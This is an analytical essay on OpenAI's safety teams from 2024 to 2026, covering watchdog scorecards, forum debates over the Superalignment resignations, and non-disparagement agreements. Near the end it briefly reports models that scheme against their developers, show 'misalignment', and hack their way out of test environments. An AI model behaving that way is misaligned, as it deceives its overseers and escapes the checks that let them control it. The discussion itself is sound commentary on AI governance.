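Reviewers do sometimes consider whether a company has a safety team. In 2026 they slightly raised the safety framework grades of two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, because both had dedicated safety teams. The report also criticised xAI for showing no evidence of a meaningful safety team. These companies publish little or no policy to grade, so the existence of a team was informative. OpenAI publishes far more, and none of the report's four main recommendations to it concerns how it organises its safety staff.

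One of them does concern their authority. The report urged OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that recommends safeguards. That weakness exists whether or not OpenAI has a separate Preparedness team, and it more directly affects who can stop a release.

Departures can affect the governance grade, because one indicator covers whether employees feel able to raise concerns. Reviewers thought OpenAI's record on this did not match its whistleblowing policy, and the report cited its alleged firing of Ryan Beiermeister, a policy executive. OpenAI still got a C for governance, up from D+ in 2024. The institute admits that relying on documented practices may undervalue things that are hard to measure, such as safety culture. Leike's main complaint on leaving was about safety culture, so this is a serious gap for anyone using the grades to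 judge the closures.

### SaferAI and the White House commitments

SaferAI rates the safety frameworks that companies publish. It looks at how a company identifies risks, whether it sets measurable thresholds for action, what safeguards it promises, and how it governs the process. In 2025 it gave OpenAI 33%, just behind Anthropic's 35% and ahead of Meta (22%), Google DeepMind (20%) and xAI (18%). It rated none of them better than "weak". OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind, whose score had fallen since the first ratings in October 2024.

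Team structure can count under governance, which includes whether somebody is clearly responsible for each risk and whether anyone independent oversees the work. But a rating of a published framework depends mainly on its text. If OpenAI broke up the Preparedness team and left its *Preparedness Framework* unchanged, most of the rating would stay the same. A rater who looked beyond the document could mark the company down if it was unclear who was now responsible for the biological and cyber risks.

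SaferAI's ratings and the Future of Life Institute's grades are not fully independent. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the safety frameworks domain, although the institute's own reviewers decide the grades. For existential safety, it uses AI Lab Watch's list of published research, with later papers added. An omission from that list could affect both AI Lab Watch's scorecard and the institute's.

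OpenAI did better in an August 2025 academic audit of whether companies had kept their voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and trust, ranking first. It was one of seven companies that made the commitments in July 2023, and nine more joined over the following year.

That result is compatible with OpenAI's third place on AI Lab Watch a month earlier. The White House commitments included testing models before release, and OpenAI didn't need a team working on superintelligence to do that well. OpenAI made its 20% pledge in the same month as those commitments, but separately from them. Stein-Perlman gave over a fifth of AI Lab Watch's total weight to preventing scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals while working against them. The Superalignment team had worked on problems of that kind. OpenAI scored 2% in that category in July 2025, and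 Google DeepMind scored highest, with 8%.

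## The forum debate on whether integration meant lower priority

The scorecards barely covered how OpenAI organised its safety staff. People on LessWrong and the EA Forum cared about it much more, and in 2024 they argued at length over what the Superalignment resignations meant. Much of the argument took place under Stein-Perlman's running log, *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*. He started it before anyone had reported that the team was closing, so most commenters tried to explain why Sutskever and Leike had left, and few discussed whether moving the team's work elsewhere might be a good idea.

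### Safety-washing or a lost power struggle

Thane Ruthenis called the resignations good news in a comment reprinted in *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024), by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. OpenAI's actions in 2023 had briefly made Ruthenis hopeful, but commitments like Superalignment now looked like "just safety-washing and virtue signaling". Ruthenis thought OpenAI would only ever do alignment work that didn't slow the race to build more capable models. In Ruthenis's view, losing the alignment staff did little harm because they had no power to change the company's direction, and it was better for that lack of power to be in the open.

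Another commenter asked how Ruthenis could have been so sure beforehand. The reasons given in reply were OpenAI's enthusiasm for selling AI, the board fight of November 2023, the reported plans to spend trillions of dollars on chip production, and the team's research approach, which was supposedly what a company would pick if it only wanted to look safe. The last reason is weak. Leike championed the approach and resigned partly because OpenAI wouldn't give it enough compute, which suggests he wasn't pursuing it for publicity.

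Another commenter thought OpenAI contained competing factions. The safety faction, including Sutskever and Leike, wanted the Superalignment team, while Altman's faction may have wanted it too, tolerated it, or agreed to it for the publicity. The commenter argued that if OpenAI had cared only about appearances, it would have courted policymakers, most of whom had never heard of Superalignment, and spent its money on marketing and lobbying instead of publishing good but obscure research on AI governance. The commenter agreed that OpenAI had been drifting towards safety-washing, but blamed commercial pressure and the safety faction's loss of power. In their view, the board fight could have gone the other way, and the drift could still reverse, though that seemed improbable.

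The reply was that this changed nothing in practice. If Altman's faction could drive out the safety faction and cut back its work, then OpenAI's values were roughly those of Altman's faction, and the safety faction was "a rounding error". The publicity could also have served a longer-term purpose, since a company that expects governments to consider banning or nationalising AGI research would benefit from a record of having taken the danger seriously early.

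The rejoinder fairly describes who won, but the two readings lead to different forecasts. If the safety work was only ever for show, we would expect OpenAI never to accept a serious delay for its sake. If the safety faction had lost a struggle, it could regain strength through new staff, a bad accident or outside pressure.

The evidence on timing is mixed. Most of Kahn's sources said the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023, which fits the view that the safety faction declined because it lost the board fight. But one LessWrong commenter thought that OpenAI had already run very short of compute in 2023, that the team was missing out, and that this helped turn Sutskever against Altman. If so, the safety faction's decline began before the board fight and helped cause it.

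### What the departures could show

The most complete argument based on the departures came from outside the forums. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib wrote that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world for someone worried about AI risk, because it had the best models to study, excellent colleagues and a lot of money, and its staff would be well placed to raise the alarm. He reasoned that people who believed the danger was serious would leave only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its support for safety work.

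Salib considered two other explanations. The first was that the team had become obsolete and its leaders were trying to stay relevant, but he thought Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to prestigious work on making AI more capable within OpenAI. The second was that people inside the company had come to disagree honestly about the risk. Even in that case, he thought disbanding the team ten months after creating it was "wildly irresponsible".

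The same inference came up on the EA Forum, in a discussion of whether 80,000 Hours should still recommend jobs at OpenAI. One commenter argued that a company going badly wrong needs more safety-conscious staff, and that the departures were alarming because those who left must have considered this. Another pointed out that people also quit because they are burnt out or because a public resignation might push the company to change.

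Salib's premise that there was only one reason to leave is too strong. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman and lost, which is reason enough to leave even a company that handles safety well. Sources told Vox that safety-minded employees had lost faith in Altman personally, and people can distrust their chief executive even when their team is well funded. Employees could also leave for a competitor. Schulman, who took over the alignment work in May, left in August for Anthropic, where he could presumably keep working on the same problems.

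Mowshowitz accepted that the two resignations alone could have been fallout from the board fight, but he based his argument on the larger pattern. He argued that leaving OpenAI meant giving up a lot, and that many of its top safety staff had now left anyway. He listed seven safety researchers who had left within six months. The table shows how they left and what they had said publicly by late May 2024. It adds Cullen O'Keefe, who appeared on other lists.

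| Person | Exit | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Resigned | Leaving for a personal project; confident OpenAI would build safe AGI |
| Jan Leike | Resigned | Disagreed with the leadership's priorities |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Resigned | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly |
| William Saunders | Resigned | "No comment" |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Dismissal | OpenAI alleged a leak |
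| Pavel Izmailov | Dismissal | OpenAI alleged a leak |
| Ryan Lowe | Left | No reason given; had new projects |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Left | New job at the Institute for Law & AI |

Only two of the eight had said they left because they had lost confidence in the company. Aschenbrenner and Izmailov were dismissed, so their exits are not evidence that they had lost confidence. The dismissals may still be evidence of hostility towards safety staff, and Mowshowitz thought the alleged leak sounded technical and harmless.

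Mowshowitz compared the seven departures he counted with a Superalignment team of about 20. This overstates the loss because one of the seven, Kokotajlo, worked on governance and was not on that team. A LessWrong commenter made a cleaner comparison, noting that four of the twelve authors on the team's main paper, about using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, had left.

Mowshowitz also asked three chatbots to name the ten people who had mattered most to AGI safety at OpenAI, and found that over 70% of them had left. A reader objected that the figure meant little without a comparison, and asked one of the chatbots for the most important people in AI capabilities. About 60% of those had left too. Chatbot rankings are a poor way to sample a workforce, but the objection is a good one because prominent people leave a fast-growing company for many reasons, and most of the lists on the forums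 didn't include a departure rate for anyone else.

Kokotajlo estimated in August that about 16 of roughly 30 AGI safety staff remained. This estimate, the basis of Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), had a better denominator. The later departures included Schulman, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and Jan Hendrik Kirchner. Kokotajlo described the exits as "people sort of individually giving up" and said staff who focused on AGI safety were increasingly marginalised. He also spoke of a "chilling effect" on publishing research about the risks of AGI. But he could not speak for everyone who had left, and he had resigned in April, before most of the others.

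Kokotajlo, one of OpenAI's harshest critics, also gave some evidence on the other side. He told Goldman that some of the remaining Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, which is roughly what OpenAI had said integration would mean.

### How non-disparagement agreements obscured the evidence

Departing OpenAI staff had 60 days to sign a "general release". The phrase usually means a waiver of legal claims, but OpenAI's version included a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Stein-Perlman had tracked these agreements, which staff were forbidden to reveal. Kokotajlo refused to sign, at the risk of losing equity that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Kelsey Piper of Vox made the terms public on 17 May 2024, the day Leike explained his resignation.

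The LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed such agreements, five of whom had publicly reported being released from them. It asked former employees who were free to speak to say so, which would make the silence of the others easier to notice. But one former employee who got an email lifting the ban on criticism thought the ban on mentioning the agreement still applied, and asked OpenAI for permission before telling anyone.

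Until then, a quiet exit had been mild evidence that someone had no serious complaint, but afterwards it was hardly evidence of anything. Some observers still tried to interpret the departures. Leike's first announcement was just "I resigned", and James Miller argued that leaving out the customary praise was itself a criticism. Leike confirmed this within days. Sutskever's praise was harder to interpret. Lukas Gloor thought Sutskever had either given in to pressure or was not very worried about the company. The published terms banned criticism but did not require praise, so Sutskever's statement deserves some weight.

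Saunders's "no comment" in the spring was evidently a poor guide to his opinion of OpenAI. Goldman reported that by August Saunders and Kokotajlo had written to the sponsor of a California AI safety bill that the company's objections to it "do not seem in good faith".

The non-disparagement agreements explained only part of the silence. In the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a signatory who now worked at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, said the threat of financial penalties had never affected their decisions. Ordinary confidentiality agreements mattered more, because they covered anything a person had seen inside the company. AI companies could also be less willing to collaborate with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still worked there. Many researchers also wanted to be seen as neutral experts. Even if OpenAI released everyone from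 the ban on criticism, outsiders would still hear little about how it allocated compute or staff.

Mowshowitz thought the silence showed that the people leaving did not believe OpenAI was about to cause a catastrophe, because anyone who believed that would presumably have broken their agreement. A gradual fall in the priority of safety work would not give anyone such a clear reason to do so.

### Brundage's friendly exit

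Miles Brundage left OpenAI on good terms in October 2024, so the end of his AGI Readiness team was harder to use against the company. The journalist Garrison Lovely still tried to do so in an article he shared on the EA Forum. He noted that OpenAI's non-profit status had helped attract Brundage, and that OpenAI was reportedly planning to become a for-profit company to keep $6.6 billion of new investment. Brundage had also written that he had already told executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do, and Lovely quoted one observer who concluded that they weren't listening.

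Lovely then suggested why someone in Brundage's position might stay polite. A public attack puts pressure on a company but also discourages safety-minded people from joining, which could do real harm if the leaders are still open to persuasion. Lovely admitted that Brundage might simply have few complaints.

The farewell message can't settle this, because Brundage might have written the same thing whether he was content or was unhappy and being tactful. Lovely's explanation also partly undermines his own conclusion. Brundage would have had this reason to hold back only if he thought OpenAI's leaders could still be persuaded, and a company whose leaders can be persuaded has not given up on safety.

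The figures in the article are more useful than the guesses about motive. OpenAI had about 770 employees at the time of the board fight and 1,700 a year later. Kokotajlo's estimates imply that AGI safety staff fell from about 4% of the company to about 1%. The second figure may be too low, since Kokotajlo may not have counted new recruits. Lovely overstated the loss when he wrote that more than half of these staff had left, since 14 out of 30 is just under half.

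### Who defended integration

The case for integration rests partly on precedent. TNW pointed out in 2026 that many security organisations had moved their specialists into engineering teams and called it an improvement. It also cited the risk that colleagues ignore a central team's warnings.

Hardly anyone on the forums made this case in 2024. One LessWrong commenter argued nearly the opposite, that a company should keep its ideals and its profit-making separate. The commenter's reason was that people who stand to make life-changing sums can't be expected to put ethics first. This is a reason not to put safety staff in product teams, but it applies equally to a separate safety team whose members own equity.

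Most of those who welcomed the closure were defending deprioritization rather than integration, because they thought the work wasn't needed yet or at all. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared the team's urgency to that of someone in 1925 demanding safety controls for transatlantic jets. Colin Fraser called the team's subject science fiction. The writer Gallabytes came closest to defending integration in Mowshowitz's collection. Gallabytes thought Superalignment's methods were the wrong way to control neural networks and was glad to see the resources go elsewhere. That argument depended on OpenAI spending the resources on better safety research, which nobody outside the company could check.

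### The same arguments in 2026

The end of the Mission Alignment team in February 2026 seems to have drawn little comment on either forum. Its job of promoting OpenAI's mission was very different from the technical research discussed in the 2024 threads.

The reported end of Preparedness got more attention, though little of it came from watchdogs. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, referred to concerns about "diluted safety oversight". An AI system wrote the summary, which appeared two days before OpenAI denied the story, and the OECD does not present it as its official view. The entry is therefore mainly evidence of how the news covered the story.

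Leike repeated to the Financial Times his old complaint that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of shiny products. He had left the company two years earlier, so he was no longer describing events he had seen from the inside.

Mowshowitz was much less alarmed than in 2024. In an August 2026 post, he called the reports of the team's death "greatly exaggerated" and said he trusted OpenAI not to be disbanding the group's important work. He quoted Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparedness work on self-improving AI and said his part of the team had "never been more empowered". Carroll's statement supports the company's denial but does not settle the matter, because he works for OpenAI and was describing only one of the subjects involved. Mowshowitz still found the turnover worrying, since four people had led Preparedness in three years. He said he would trust OpenAI considerably less if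 his confidence turned out to be misplaced.

He also had some sympathy for merging research and safety, provided that safety came first. He feared that safety teams would report to people with other priorities and get even fewer resources. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, was more hopeful. He said the Hugging Face break-in had shown that the company needed to change its culture, and that closer collaboration between security staff and researchers was a big part of that change.

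OpenAI's decision to slow its training that August counts against the safety-washing reading. According to Ruthenis, OpenAI would never let alignment get in the way of the race, but Altman said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment" and that it was a good time to slow down. The pseudonymous writer janus was surprised that OpenAI was the first company to slow down publicly for safety reasons, having assumed that most of the people there who worried about losing control of AI had left.

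Joshua Saxe's answer to this, which Mowshowitz quoted, was that a company whose models keep hacking their way out of their test environments has selfish reasons to stop and fix them. If alignment failures are slowing OpenAI down, fixing them is part of the race, and Ruthenis could still be right about the motive. But Ruthenis had also expected the alignment work to stay marginal, and on that point the commenter who thought the drift could reverse has been closer to right. The reversal came after an accident, and there is no sign that the old safety faction had recovered its influence.

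Mowshowitz warned in 2024 that cutting alignment work would cause OpenAI trouble with its next generation of models, probably by 2025. Serious trouble came in 2026, but it is hard to attribute to the closure of one team, because Anthropic, which kept its alignment team, also had to rewind the training of a model after an alignment mistake. Mowshowitz blamed a lack of investment across the industry.

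Safety staff also kept leaving, as expected. Heidecke, Achiam and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had all left by mid-August, but so had many others, including the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. TNW reported that Business Insider had counted twelve executive departures from OpenAI in 2026, so the 2024 objection about comparison groups applies here too.

OpenAI's own expectation did worst. In May 2024 it said it was integrating Superalignment's work more deeply with its research. More than two years later, current and former employees told Wired that the pressure to ship products still made it hard to give safety enough priority, and Mark Chen was again reorganising the safety teams to bring them closer to model development.
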